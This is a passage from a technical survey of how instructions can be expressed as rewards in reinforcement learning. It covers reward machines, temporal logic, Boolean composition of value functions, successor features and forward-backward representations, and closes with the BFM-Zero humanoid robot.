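| Value with the key | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | – |

A value function with one entry per cell has to mix the two rows. Suppose it averages the Monte Carlo returns along the shortest successful route, which passes through cells 2 and 3 once without the key and once with it. Cell 2 then gets 0.733, cell 3 gets 0.745, and cell 4 gets 1, because the route enters cell 4 only with the key. An agent that starts in cell 3 and moves to the neighbour with the higher value will go right and reach the door without the key.

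One bit of memory fixes this. Let $m$ be 0 until the agent enters cell 1 and 1 from then on, and let the state be the pair of cell and bit. The reward and the next pair now depend only on the current pair and the action, so the Bellman equation holds again. For example,

$$V^*(2,0) = 0 + 0.9 \times V^*(1,1) = 0.9 \times 0.729 = 0.656$$

The policy can step left in $(3,0)$ and right in $(3,1)$.

In many environments, the state already records what the agent is carrying, so a plain reward is enough. Whether an instruction has a Markov reward therefore depends on the state description as well as the wording. "Put the cup back where you found it" needs more memory than the instruction about the key. If the cup could have been in any of a hundred places, the agent needs seven bits to remember which one.

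### When preferences have a Markov reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found the exact condition that the key and the buttons violate. They describe a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries that produce histories with given probabilities. Four of their conditions are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, one is preferred or both are equally good.
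- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy these four axioms have a utility function $u$ over histories, and the preferred lottery is the one with the higher expected utility. This doesn't yet give a Markov reward, because $u$ can depend on the history in any way.

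The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, concerns what happens when the same transition $t$ comes before two different continuations $A$ and $B$. In terms of utilities, it requires that

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

where $t \cdot A$ means $t$ followed by $A$, and $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1. The earlier transition may shrink the difference between the continuations, but it may not reverse or enlarge it. If $B$ is the empty history, with a utility of 0, and $r(t)$ is the utility of $t$ alone, then for any continuation $h$ the axiom becomes

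$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the recursion behind the Bellman equation, written for a single history. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences can be expressed by a Markov reward and a discount of this kind if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. The discount may depend on the transition, as in White's taxi example. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adapts the fifth axiom to a fixed discount.

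The two-button task breaks the fifth axiom because pressing green in the second room is better than pressing red if the agent pressed red before, and worse if it pressed green. The difference in value between the two presses would have to change sign, and multiplying it by a discount of at least 0 cannot do that. The corridor task also breaks the axiom. If the agent has no key, going through the door is worth the same as standing still, so the difference is 0. After the agent picks up the key, the difference is 1, and multiplying 0 by a discount cannot give 1.

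*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had earlier studied "memoryless" preferences, in which putting the same first step before two continuations never changes which is better. This suggests a quick test for an instruction. If something the agent has already done could change which continuation is better, and the state does not record it, a plain reward will fail.

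Bowling and colleagues also cover rewards from an observer who sees more than the agent. Someone watching the corridor can remember the key and give the right reward at the door. But the agent's value function still needs the bit, because without it cell 3 has two correct values.

### Reward machines

A reward machine provides this kind of memory systematically. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of machine states with two rules. One determines the next machine state from the events that have just occurred, and the other determines the reward. A separate labelling function detects the events.

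In their example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state $u_0$ and moves to $u_1$ when the agent gets the coffee. Reaching the office in $u_1$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the task with a reward of 0. The coffee has the same role as the key, but the prohibition needs no memory of its own, because the agent can't earn a reward after stepping on a decoration.

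The reward is Markov for the pair $(s,u)$ of environment state and machine state, so the Bellman equation becomes

$$Q^*(s,u,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[r_u(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',u',a')\big]$$

where $r_u$ is the reward function in machine state $u$, and $u'$ is the machine state after the step. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) has a proof for a related device that an optimal policy needs only such a pair, not the full history.

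Since the agent knows the machine, it can compute the target that each step would have given in every machine state. A step from cell 3 to cell 4 gives a target of $0.9 \times 0.531 = 0.478$ without the key and $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ with it. This is the same idea as updating every goal from one transition, with machine states in place of goals.

A machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, a machine can express any reward that depends on the history only through a finite set of regular expressions, which describe patterns of events such as sequences, alternatives and repetitions. It can count to a fixed limit, so "knock three times" needs four states. No finite machine can express "knock as often as the bell rang" unless the number of rings has a limit. Standard machines output fixed numbers, but *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends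 them to noisy rewards.

### Instructions as logical formulas

Writing a machine by hand for every instruction is tedious, and many researchers use linear temporal logic (LTL) instead. An LTL formula combines basic statements, such as "the agent has the key", with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time:

- $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true eventually.
- $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ is always true.
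- $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true at the next step.
- $\varphi\ \mathsf{U}\ \psi$: $\psi$ becomes true at some point, and $\varphi$ is true until then.

"Fetch the key, then open the door" can be written as $\mathsf{F}(\text{key} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{door})$. This formula allows the agent to try the door before it has the key. If the speaker meant to forbid that, the formula is $(\neg\text{door}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{key}) \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{door}$. The English sentence is ambiguous, so whoever translates it has to choose.

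Standard algorithms convert a formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite sequences of events. Its states hold the memory that the task requires. A sequence satisfies the formula if the automaton can visit an accepting state infinitely often while reading it, so the method also covers endless tasks such as patrolling two rooms.

A formula can also be the goal input of a policy or value function. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, LTL2Action, that rewrites the formula after every step so that it contains only what remains to be done. Once the agent has the key, the goal becomes $\mathsf{F}\,\text{door}$. Because the goal changes by a fixed rule, the goal-conditioned Bellman equation needs only one change. The value of the next state becomes $\max_{a'}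 Q^*(s',a',g')$, where $g'$ is what remains of $g$ after the step.

This change links the values of different goals. The value of "fetch the key, then open the door" in cell 2 now depends on the value of "open the door" in cell 1. The agent can reuse what it has learned about opening the door, but an error in that value also affects the value of the longer instruction.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) describes a goal-conditioned policy that pursues the steps of a formula in turn, subject to safety constraints. In navigation environments, it followed new formulas without further training and outperformed earlier methods. Jackermeier and colleagues point out that considering only the current step can be short-sighted. If the agent can find an object in either of two rooms, and one room locks behind the agent, the right choice depends on where the agent has to go next.

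Their policy therefore receives the whole sequence of remaining steps. A search through the automaton finds routes that satisfy the formula. For each step of a route, the method writes one logical condition for the events that would advance the task and another for the events to avoid, both as short as possible. Suppose there are four basic statements, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the task advances when $a$ is true alone, with $b$, with $d$, or with both $b$ and $d$. The method reduces these four cases to "$a$ and not $c$". A network trained on such conditions can apply what it learned about $a$ and $c$ to combinations that were not in its training. In Jackermeier and colleagues' experiments, the policy outperformed existing methods across a wide range of tasks.

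Temporal logic makes many more instructions expressible, but it doesn't make them easier to check. These methods all assume a labelling function that correctly determines which basic statements are true in each state. A grid world provides one, but a robot in a kitchen needs a success detector for every basic statement in the formula. Someone also has to translate the instruction into logic.

### Priorities, risk and staying able to return

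Adding memory of past events is not always enough to write an instruction as a reward. Skalse and Abate studied three kinds of task under a stricter standard, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly.

The first kind has several objectives, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate proved that if a single Markov reward reproduces the desired order of policies, so does a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Except in trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express strict priorities between objectives, maximising whichever objective is doing worst, or maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold.

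"Put the cup on the shelf, but above all don't touch the plate" sets a strict priority. Suppose a short route takes two steps, with a 5% chance of touching the plate on the second, and a safe route takes five. If touching the plate ends the episode with no reward and the discount factor is 0.9, the short route is worth $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$ and the safe one $0.9^4 = 0.656$, so the robot takes the short route. A penalty of 5 for touching the plate makes it take the safe route, but if the chance of touching the plate is only 1%, the penalty has to be about 26. Any fixed penalty sets a rate at which the robot may trade safety for speed. In a finite environment, a large enough penalty makes the best policy respect the priority, but it still doesn't rank all the other policies correctly.

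Skalse and Abate's example of a risk-averse task is to prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists model such preferences with a utility that grows more and more slowly as the return increases. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can reproduce these preferences if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns differ only by a constant and a scale factor, so one return cannot be a nonlinear function of the other.

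The reason is again missing memory, since whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Under a strong penalty on variance, it should choose the number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. It can do this if the state includes its return so far. Ávila Pires and colleagues use such a running total, which they call the stock.

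A limit on risk can't always be written as a reward. Suppose a robot should be as fast as possible with at most a 5% chance of breaking something, and it can take a slow route with no risk or a fast one with an 8% risk. The slow route is better than the fast one, which exceeds the limit. But tossing a coin to choose the route is better than always taking the slow one, because the overall risk is 4% and the robot is faster on average. Mixing each option equally with the slow route has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained problems can violate independence in general. No utility function over histories can represent such preferences, so more memory can't help. The objective has to change, for example to maximising one expected return subject to a limit on another.

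The third kind of task depends on what the agent could do. "Always stay able to return to the start" requires the agent to avoid places from which it can't return, even if it never does return. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this instruction, for instance by penalizing the agent for entering any state from which it can't get back to the start. But which states those are depends on the transition probabilities, and Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward works for a modal task in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

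A universal value function could supply the missing information. With the start state as the goal, $V^*(s,\text{start})$ is positive exactly when the agent can return to the start from $s$. The penalty could therefore be based on a learned estimate of $V^*$, though it would be only as accurate as that estimate.

### Comparing goal languages

Most alternatives to a Markov reward also fail to express some objectives. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms and determines, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first is at least as expressive as the second. This means that the first can produce every policy ordering that the second can, in every environment. Reward machines, LTL and the long-run average reward can each express something that neither of the other two can.

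An LTL formula is either true or false for a trajectory, so it can't rank three outcomes as good, better and best. The average reward doesn't depend on anything that affects only a finite stretch at the beginning of a trajectory. With discounting, neither reward machines nor plain Markov rewards can make an arbitrarily small change in the policy cause a large drop in value.

The instruction "keep the door shut" illustrates this last difference. Without a discount of 0 at the goal, a reward at every step while the door is shut measures how long it stays shut. If a policy has a 0.1% chance at each step of letting the door open for good, its value at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 91% of a perfect policy's. Under the formula $\mathsf{G}\,\text{shut}$ it scores 0, because the door is certain to open eventually. The discounted reward expresses a different instruction from the formula, though often one closer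 to what people mean.

Subramani and colleagues considered only policies that depend on the current state, and they left open which of the more expressive languages an agent can optimise in practice. Abel and Ho discuss how goals combine, and they also list goal languages by how much they can express and by whether they support dynamic programming, the family of methods that compute values with Bellman backups. Some of their entries are listed below.

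| Goal language | Dynamic programming | Expressive power |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Yes | Baseline |
| Average reward | Yes | Greater |
| Risk-sensitive objectives | Yes | Greater |
| Constraints | Yes | Greater |
| Strict priorities | No | Greater |
| Good-enough thresholds | Unknown | Greater |
| Temporal logic and reward machines | Yes | Greater, including order in time |

Bellman backups therefore usually still work without a plain Markov reward. For temporal logic, however, the "yes" applies to the enlarged state, which includes the memory. The last column is also a simplification. Subramani and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can express some orderings that an average reward cannot, so the average reward is not strictly more expressive.

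### Adding the history to the state

A common reply to all these results is that the designer can always add the history to the state. For preferences that satisfy the four classical axioms this is correct. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a transition $t$ after a history $h$ as the increase in utility,

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so maximising their undiscounted sum carries out the goal.

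The drawback is the number of histories. Even in the corridor, ten moves left or right make 1,024 action sequences, while the cell and the key bit have at most ten combinations. A robot with a camera will never see the same history twice, so it can learn about one only by generalizing from others. Reward machines help by keeping only the distinctions that matter for the task, but some tasks still need a lot of memory. If a robot has to complete ten errands in any order and the state doesn't show which are done, it has to distinguish 1,024 combinations of finished errands.

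Letting the reward depend on the full history also does not help with every kind of task. A limit on risk still can't be written as a reward, because the preference violates the independence axiom. And since a history contains only what happened, it doesn't show whether the agent could have returned to the start.

The theorems apply to tasks that someone has already defined exactly, so they don't settle whether a cup lying on its side counts as "on the shelf". The table shows what each kind of instruction requires once its meaning is clear, assuming the state includes the objects mentioned.

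| Kind of instruction | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| End state | "Put the red cup on the shelf" | Plain reward |
| Order | "Fetch the key, then open the door" | Added memory, unless the state shows who has the key |
| "Never" | "Never touch the plate" | Plain reward, with the episode ending at a violation; a changed objective if the prohibition has strict priority |
| "Keep" | "Keep the door shut" | Plain reward at every step; added memory to count a fixed time; a changed objective if a single lapse in an endless task means failure |
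| "Every" | "Water every plant" | Plain reward if the state shows which plants are wet; otherwise one bit of added memory per plant |
| "With little risk" | "Carry the tray with little risk of a spill" | Added memory of the return so far for a risk-averse utility; a changed objective for a fixed limit on risk |
| "Stay able to" | "Stay able to return to the start" | Plain reward in one known environment; no reduction to a single reward for all environments |

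## Computing values for new goals from learned parts

An agent that has learned one set of values for reaching $g_1$ and another for reaching $g_2$ might be able to compute values for the instruction "reach $g_1$ or $g_2$" from them. If so, a small number of learned functions would cover a very large number of instructions.

This often fails with ordinary value functions. Suppose the agent has two actions, each of which ends the episode. Action $a$ leads to $g_1$ or $g_2$ with probability 0.5 each. Action $b$ leads to $g_1$ with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails.

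| Action | Value for $g_1$ | Value for $g_2$ | Larger of the two | True value for "$g_1$ or $g_2$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| $b$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that takes the larger value chooses $b$, which fails 40% of the time, even though $a$ never fails. Adding the values works here because the two outcomes exclude each other and the agent has no decisions to make after the first action. In cell 3 of the five-cell corridor, however, each end has a value of 0.9, so the sum is 1.8, but the value of "go to either end" is only 0.9.

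In Abel and Ho's example for "and", one goal for a rat is to get a big cheese and a small blue one, and another is to get the big cheese and a small pink one. The best path for each goal bends towards its small cheese. The average of the two paths might lead straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, so a rat that wants all three has to work out a new path. In both examples, the agent loses information it needs for the combined goal because it optimises for each goal separately before combining the results.

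### Logic on extended value functions

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) gives conditions under which an agent can combine values it has already learned and get exact results. The method keeps more information than an ordinary value function, which describes only the route to the nearest acceptable goal.

Suppose task A is to end in cell 1 or 5 of the corridor, and task B is to end in cell 3 or 5. "A and B" then means ending in cell 5. Stepping left from cell 2, into cell 1, is worth 1 for A and 0.81 for B. Stepping right, into cell 3, is worth 0.81 for A and 1 for B. The smaller value is 0.81 for both steps, so the agent can't tell from these smaller values that it should go right.

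An extended value function $\bar Q(s,g,a)$ stores a separate value for every possible end state $g$, whether or not the task accepts it. It uses the reward

$$\bar r(s,g,a) = \begin{cases} \bar r_{\min} & \text{if } s \text{ is an end state other than } g \\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar r_{\min}$ is a penalty so large that the agent never ends anywhere but $g$. The largest value over all $g$ is the ordinary value of the task. The rules for combining tasks are

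$$\bar Q_{A \text{ or } B} = \max(\bar Q_A, \bar Q_B), \qquad \bar Q_{A \text{ and } B} = \min(\bar Q_A, \bar Q_B), \qquad \bar Q_{\text{not } A} = \bar Q_{\text{all}} + \bar Q_{\text{none}} - \bar Q_A$$

Here $\bar Q_{\text{all}}$ belongs to the task that accepts every end state, and $\bar Q_{\text{none}}$ to the task that accepts none.

In the corridor, the agent can end an episode by choosing to stay in cell 1, 3 or 5. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and ending the episode gives 2 in an acceptable cell and −0.1 in any other. The values of the best action from cell 2 are as follows.

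| Task | End in cell 1 | End in cell 3 | End in cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cell 1 or 5) | 1.9 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| B (cell 3 or 5) | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| A or B | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| A and B | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| Not A | −0.2 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| All cells acceptable | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| No cell acceptable | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

For "A and B", the highest value is now 1.7, for cell 5, so the agent goes right.

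The proof that these rules are exact assumes that all tasks share the same states, actions and deterministic transitions, that they differ only in the rewards for end states, and that rewards are not discounted. For the rules to satisfy all the laws of logic, such as that "A and not A" accepts nothing, each end state must have one of two possible rewards.

"And" also has a narrower meaning here than in the rat's case. It means that a single end state satisfies both descriptions, such as an object that is both red and a key. The rat has to visit several places in one trip, which no combination of single end states can express.

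In a maze with four rooms, an agent learned to reach either top room and, as a separate task, to reach either left room. It could then solve all 16 tasks that combine these two, including "one or the other but not both". In a video game with objects in two shapes and three colours, Nangue Tasse and colleagues represented the extended values with a UVFA. The agent learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares, and could then collect blue squares without further training.

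*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that every extended value function in a deterministic environment consists of pieces of just two, $\bar Q_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar Q_{\text{none}}$. In the table, every entry in the first five rows also appears in one of the last two. The agent can therefore apply "or", "and" and "not" to sets of acceptable end states instead of to values, then look up the values for the resulting set. In effect, it needs only one goal-conditioned value function and a list of acceptable goals.

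This fails when transitions are random. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof constructed an environment that works like the example with actions $a$ and $b$. With two goals, one action always reaches $g_1$ and another always reaches $g_2$, each with a penalty of 0.5. A third action reaches one of the two goals at random, with a penalty of 0.125. For either goal alone, the action that always reaches it is worth 0.5 and the random action is worth 0.375. For "$g_1$ or $g_2$", the random action is worth 0.875 and the other two are still worth 0.5, so the best action for the combined goal is not the best for either goal alone. With $n$ goals, the construction has a different best action for each of the $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of goals, so ten goals need 1,023 different actions.

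How much this matters depends on how random the transitions are. Nangue Tasse and colleagues reported policies identical or very close to optimal in their tests with random transitions. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof trained agents in a maze with 16 goals, where moves slipped in the wrong direction with a probability of up to 0.5. Combined policies stayed near the optimum when slips were rare and fell further below it as slips became more common. Looking up values for a set of goals kept policies closer to the optimum than the original rules did, perhaps because "not" adds and subtracts three learned functions, which combines their errors.

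### From instructions to formulas

A formula such as "red and not ball" is close to the English phrase "a red object that is not a ball", so a language model can try to translate the phrase into the formula. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2025) tested this in BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent picks up objects of six colours and three types. *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Compositional Policies* (2021) describes an earlier form of the approach.

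The agent first learns extended value functions for the nine attributes, which takes 19 million steps. For each instruction it then receives, a language model (GPT-4 or GPT-3.5) proposes ten formulas. The value functions have names like "Symbol_0", which don't show which attribute each one stands for. The agent runs each formula's policy for 100 episodes. If the policy succeeds in at least 92% of them, the agent adds the instruction and formula to a collection of examples. With each later instruction, the model receives up to ten relevant examples from this collection. When two formulas work for the same instruction, the agent keeps the shorter one.

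The agent reached a 92% success rate on 162 instructions, matching an oracle policy that Cohen and colleagues treat as the upper bound. A single network that took the sentence and the image as input reached only 80% after the same number of steps, even with the first agent's 19 million preparatory steps included in its total.

The result supports using formulas to reuse what an agent has learned, but the conditions were favourable. Every instruction describes one object by at most one colour and one type, so each has an exact formula. The agent also finds the right formula partly by trial, with up to 1,000 episodes for one sentence, and receives feedback each time on whether it picked up the right object. A kitchen robot doesn't have time for so many trials or access to such reliable feedback.

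A language module can also produce the set of acceptable goals directly. Colas, Akakzia and colleagues (2020) did this in *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation* for a simulated robot arm with three coloured blocks. The arm had already learned, without language, to produce 35 arrangements, each described by nine yes-or-no facts such as "red is above green". A generative network then learned to propose arrangements that would satisfy a sentence, given the sentence and the current arrangement. On average, nearly 17 arrangements were acceptable for one sentence, but the training data contained only about a fifth of them.

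For an "or" between two sentences, the agent takes the union of their sets of acceptable arrangements. For "and" it takes the intersection, and for "not" it takes the arrangements it knows that are outside the set. It carried out single instructions on the first attempt 89% of the time and logical combinations 74% of the time. After a failure it could try another acceptable arrangement, and within five attempts the rates rose to 99% and 94%. Using sets avoids having to place one vector somewhere between many acceptable pictures, but it relies on a short list of facts that describes every scene.

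None of these formulas can express order, as in "fetch the key, then open the door". Skill machines, a 2024 extension of the algebra, add order with a reward machine that selects a new Boolean formula at each stage of the task. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested them on instructions such as delivering coffee and mail to an office, in either order, without stepping on decorations. In *ARM-FM* (2025), large pretrained models write the reward machine, including the functions that detect events, and attach a short instruction to each machine state. The policy receives an embedding of that instruction, so it can share what it learns between similar steps of different tasks.

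### Successor features

The methods so far combine goals that an agent either reaches or doesn't. Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, handle rewards that are weighted sums. They assume that the reward for a transition is

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features, such as "the cup arrived on the shelf" and "the gripper touched the plate", and $w$ says how much each one matters. Instead of the expected reward, the agent learns the expected discounted sum of each feature under a policy $\pi$. This obeys a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards:

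$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

The value for any weights is then an inner product, $Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$, with no further learning.

The robot in the earlier example has a short route to the shelf, with a 5% chance of touching the plate, and a longer safe route. At a discount factor of 0.9, the successor features for (cup, plate) are (0.855, 0.045) for the short route and (0.656, 0) for the safe one. With weights (1, 0), the short route is better. If the user asks the robot to be careful and the weights become (1, −5), the short route is worth $0.855 - 5 \times 0.045 = 0.63$, less than the safe route's 0.656, so the robot switches to the safe route.

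Successor features also give the right answer for the two actions at the start of this section, because they record the chance of each outcome separately. If the features are "arrived at $g_1$" and "arrived at $g_2$", action $a$ has successor features (0.5, 0.5) and action $b$ has (0.6, 0). The weights (1, 1) then give a value of 1.0 for $a$ and 0.6 for $b$.

However, each $\psi^\pi$ belongs to one policy, and the best policy for new weights may be one the agent has never learned. Generalised policy improvement evaluates all the stored policies under the new weights and, in each state, takes the action with the highest value under any of them. If the stored values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, but it may not be optimal.

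*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) made the policy an input. One network $\psi(s,a,z)$ covers a family of policies, where $z$ identifies the policy trained for the weights $z$. The value of that policy for a task $w$ is $\psi(s,a,z) \cdot w$. If $z = w$, this is a universal value function with the weights as its goal, as *Robust Successor Features* (2026) points out. The agent can also apply generalised policy improvement over other values of $z$, which helps when the network is less accurate at $w$ than at weights it has seen more often.

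To use such a model for a new reward, the agent needs the weights. If it has a set of states with known rewards, it can find them by linear regression, as *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes:

$$w = \arg\min_{w'}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(r(s) - \phi(s) \cdot w')^2\big]$$

This approach works well only if the features can express the reward. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) notes that such features always exist, since the reward itself could be one of them. But a designer who doesn't know the future tasks can't choose features this way, so where they should come from remains an open question.

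### Predicting where the agent will be

One answer is to use a separate feature for every state. The successor features are then the discounted number of future visits to each state, called the occupancy:

$$M^\pi(s,a,s^+) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, P(s_{t+1} = s^+ \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi)$$

It obeys its own Bellman equation, in which the next state takes the place of the reward:

$$M^\pi(s,a,s^+) = p(s^+|s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, M^\pi(s',\pi(s'),s^+)$$

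If the reward depends only on the state reached, the value is $Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s^+} M^\pi(s,a,s^+)\, r(s^+)$. Suppose the policy in the corridor always steps right and keeps pushing against the wall in cell 5. From cell 3, it visits cell 4 once and cell 5 at every later step, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ the occupancies of cells 1 to 5 are (0, 0, 0, 1, 9). With a reward of 1 in cell 5, the value from cell 3 is 9. Adding a reward of −2 in cell 4 lowers it to 7. These values depend on how long the policy stays at a goal as well as whether it gets there.

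The table of occupancies is too large for most environments, and each policy has its own. Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, address both problems. They approximate the occupancy by an inner product of two learned vectors with $d$ numbers each:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+) \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s^+)\,\rho(s^+), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z) \cdot z$$

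Here $\rho(s^+)$ is how common $s^+$ is in the training data. The forward vector $F$ describes where the agent will go from $s$, the backward vector $B$ describes a state as a destination, and the task vector $z$ selects a policy. If we put this approximation into the formula for the value, we get

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{s^+ \sim \rho}\big[r(s^+)\,B(s^+)\big]$$

The expectation on the right does not depend on the policy. This gives the formula for the task vector:

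$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$$

With $z = z_r$, the policy chooses the actions with the highest value under its own value function, which makes it optimal. When the goal is to be at a single state $g$, the vector is $z_g = B(g)$.

Training needs no rewards. It takes a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, a random $z$ and an unrelated state $s^+$, and minimises

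$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s^+) - \gamma \bar F(s',\pi_z(s'),z)\cdot \bar B(s^+)\big)^2\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\big]$$

where the bars mark copies that training treats as fixed. The first term makes the occupancy before the step equal $\gamma$ times the occupancy after it. The second raises the occupancy of the state that the agent actually entered.

A forward-backward model can handle "or" even when outcomes are random. For "$g_1$ or $g_2$", the agent gives a reward of 1 to each stored state that satisfies either description and computes $z$ from these rewards. It can handle "and" and "not" in the same way, by applying them to each state separately. The agent now combines the goals before choosing a policy, and since $F$ takes $z$ as an input, the model has a separate policy for the combined goal.

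### What "any reward" covers

*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) restates the formal result that $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal for any bounded reward $r$ if the decomposition is exact for every $z$ and every $\pi_z$ maximises $F \cdot z$.

The decomposition usually can't be exact when $z$ has fewer numbers than there are states. Suppose $d = 2$ in the corridor and the backward vector of cell $c$ is $(1, c)$. If all cells are equally common, a reward of 1 in cell 3 gives $z = (0.2, 0.6)$. A reward of 0.5 in cell 2 and 0.5 in cell 4 gives the same $z$, and therefore the same policy. But if the agent can stay where it is, no single policy is optimal for both rewards, because the best policy for the first stays in cell 3 and the best policy for the second leaves it.

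A real model's vectors have at most a few hundred numbers, but the variety of states is practically unlimited, so many different rewards must share a vector. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes $B$ as capturing the "low-frequency" features, which summarise where the agent will be over long periods. Fine distinctions are lost first. A cup standing on the shelf and a cup held just above it may have nearly the same backward vector, although only one satisfies the instruction.

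Learned models also fail to satisfy their own equations. An occupancy can't be negative, but Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that existing models predicted many negative occupancies for a simulated walking robot, and others that were far too large. Enlarging the networks didn't help. They attribute part of the problem to actions missing from the recordings, which also affects Q-learning on fixed datasets. Their method uses the asymmetric loss from implicit Q-learning, so that training evaluates only recorded actions, and adds more expressive networks. It had the best or nearly the best results on two standard benchmarks.

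*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) shows the effect in a small maze. Jeen removed all leftward steps from the data and trained a forward-backward model to reach two goals. The model overestimated the value of the missing steps and reached neither goal. A version that lowers the values of unrecorded actions reached both.

Another limit is the assumption that transitions stay the same when goals change. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained such models on 9-by-9 grids whose layout could be shuffled. In a single layout, the agent adapted to new rewards regardless of how many there were. When training covered several layouts, performance collapsed because the model averaged over transitions it couldn't tell apart. Adding an estimate of the current layout learned from the agent's recent steps restored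 much of the performance.

### One policy for a humanoid robot

BFM-Zero applies forward-backward representations to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. "BFM" stands for behavioural foundation model, a single policy that a user can direct to many tasks without retraining it. The user can specify a task in three ways:

- **A reward function:** the agent evaluates it on stored states and computes $z$ with the formula above.
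- **A pose:** $z$ is the backward vector of that pose.
- **A motion:** the agent uses a sequence of task vectors, each the sum of the backward vectors of the next few frames.

Li and colleagues trained the policy in simulation on thousands of copies of the robot in parallel. Most movements a humanoid can make are useless or dangerous, so they added two more value functions. One penalises movements that could damage the robot, and the other rewards movements that resemble 40 recordings of people, each several minutes long. They also varied the robot's mass, friction and sensor noise, and gave the policy a short history of observations. On the physical robot, the policy followed motions, took up poses, responded to reward functions and recovered from strong pushes.

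They measured how much making the policy robust reduced its performance in simulation. The first row of the table shows an idealised version, which had complete information and fixed physics and could not run on the real robot. Better policies have higher rewards and lower values for both errors.

| Version | Simulator and test motions | Average reward | Tracking error | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
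| Idealised | Isaac, same collection as in training | 299 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Deployable | Isaac, same collection | 222 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Deployable | MuJoCo, same collection | 207 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Deployable | MuJoCo, different collection | 207 | 1.03 | 1.47 |

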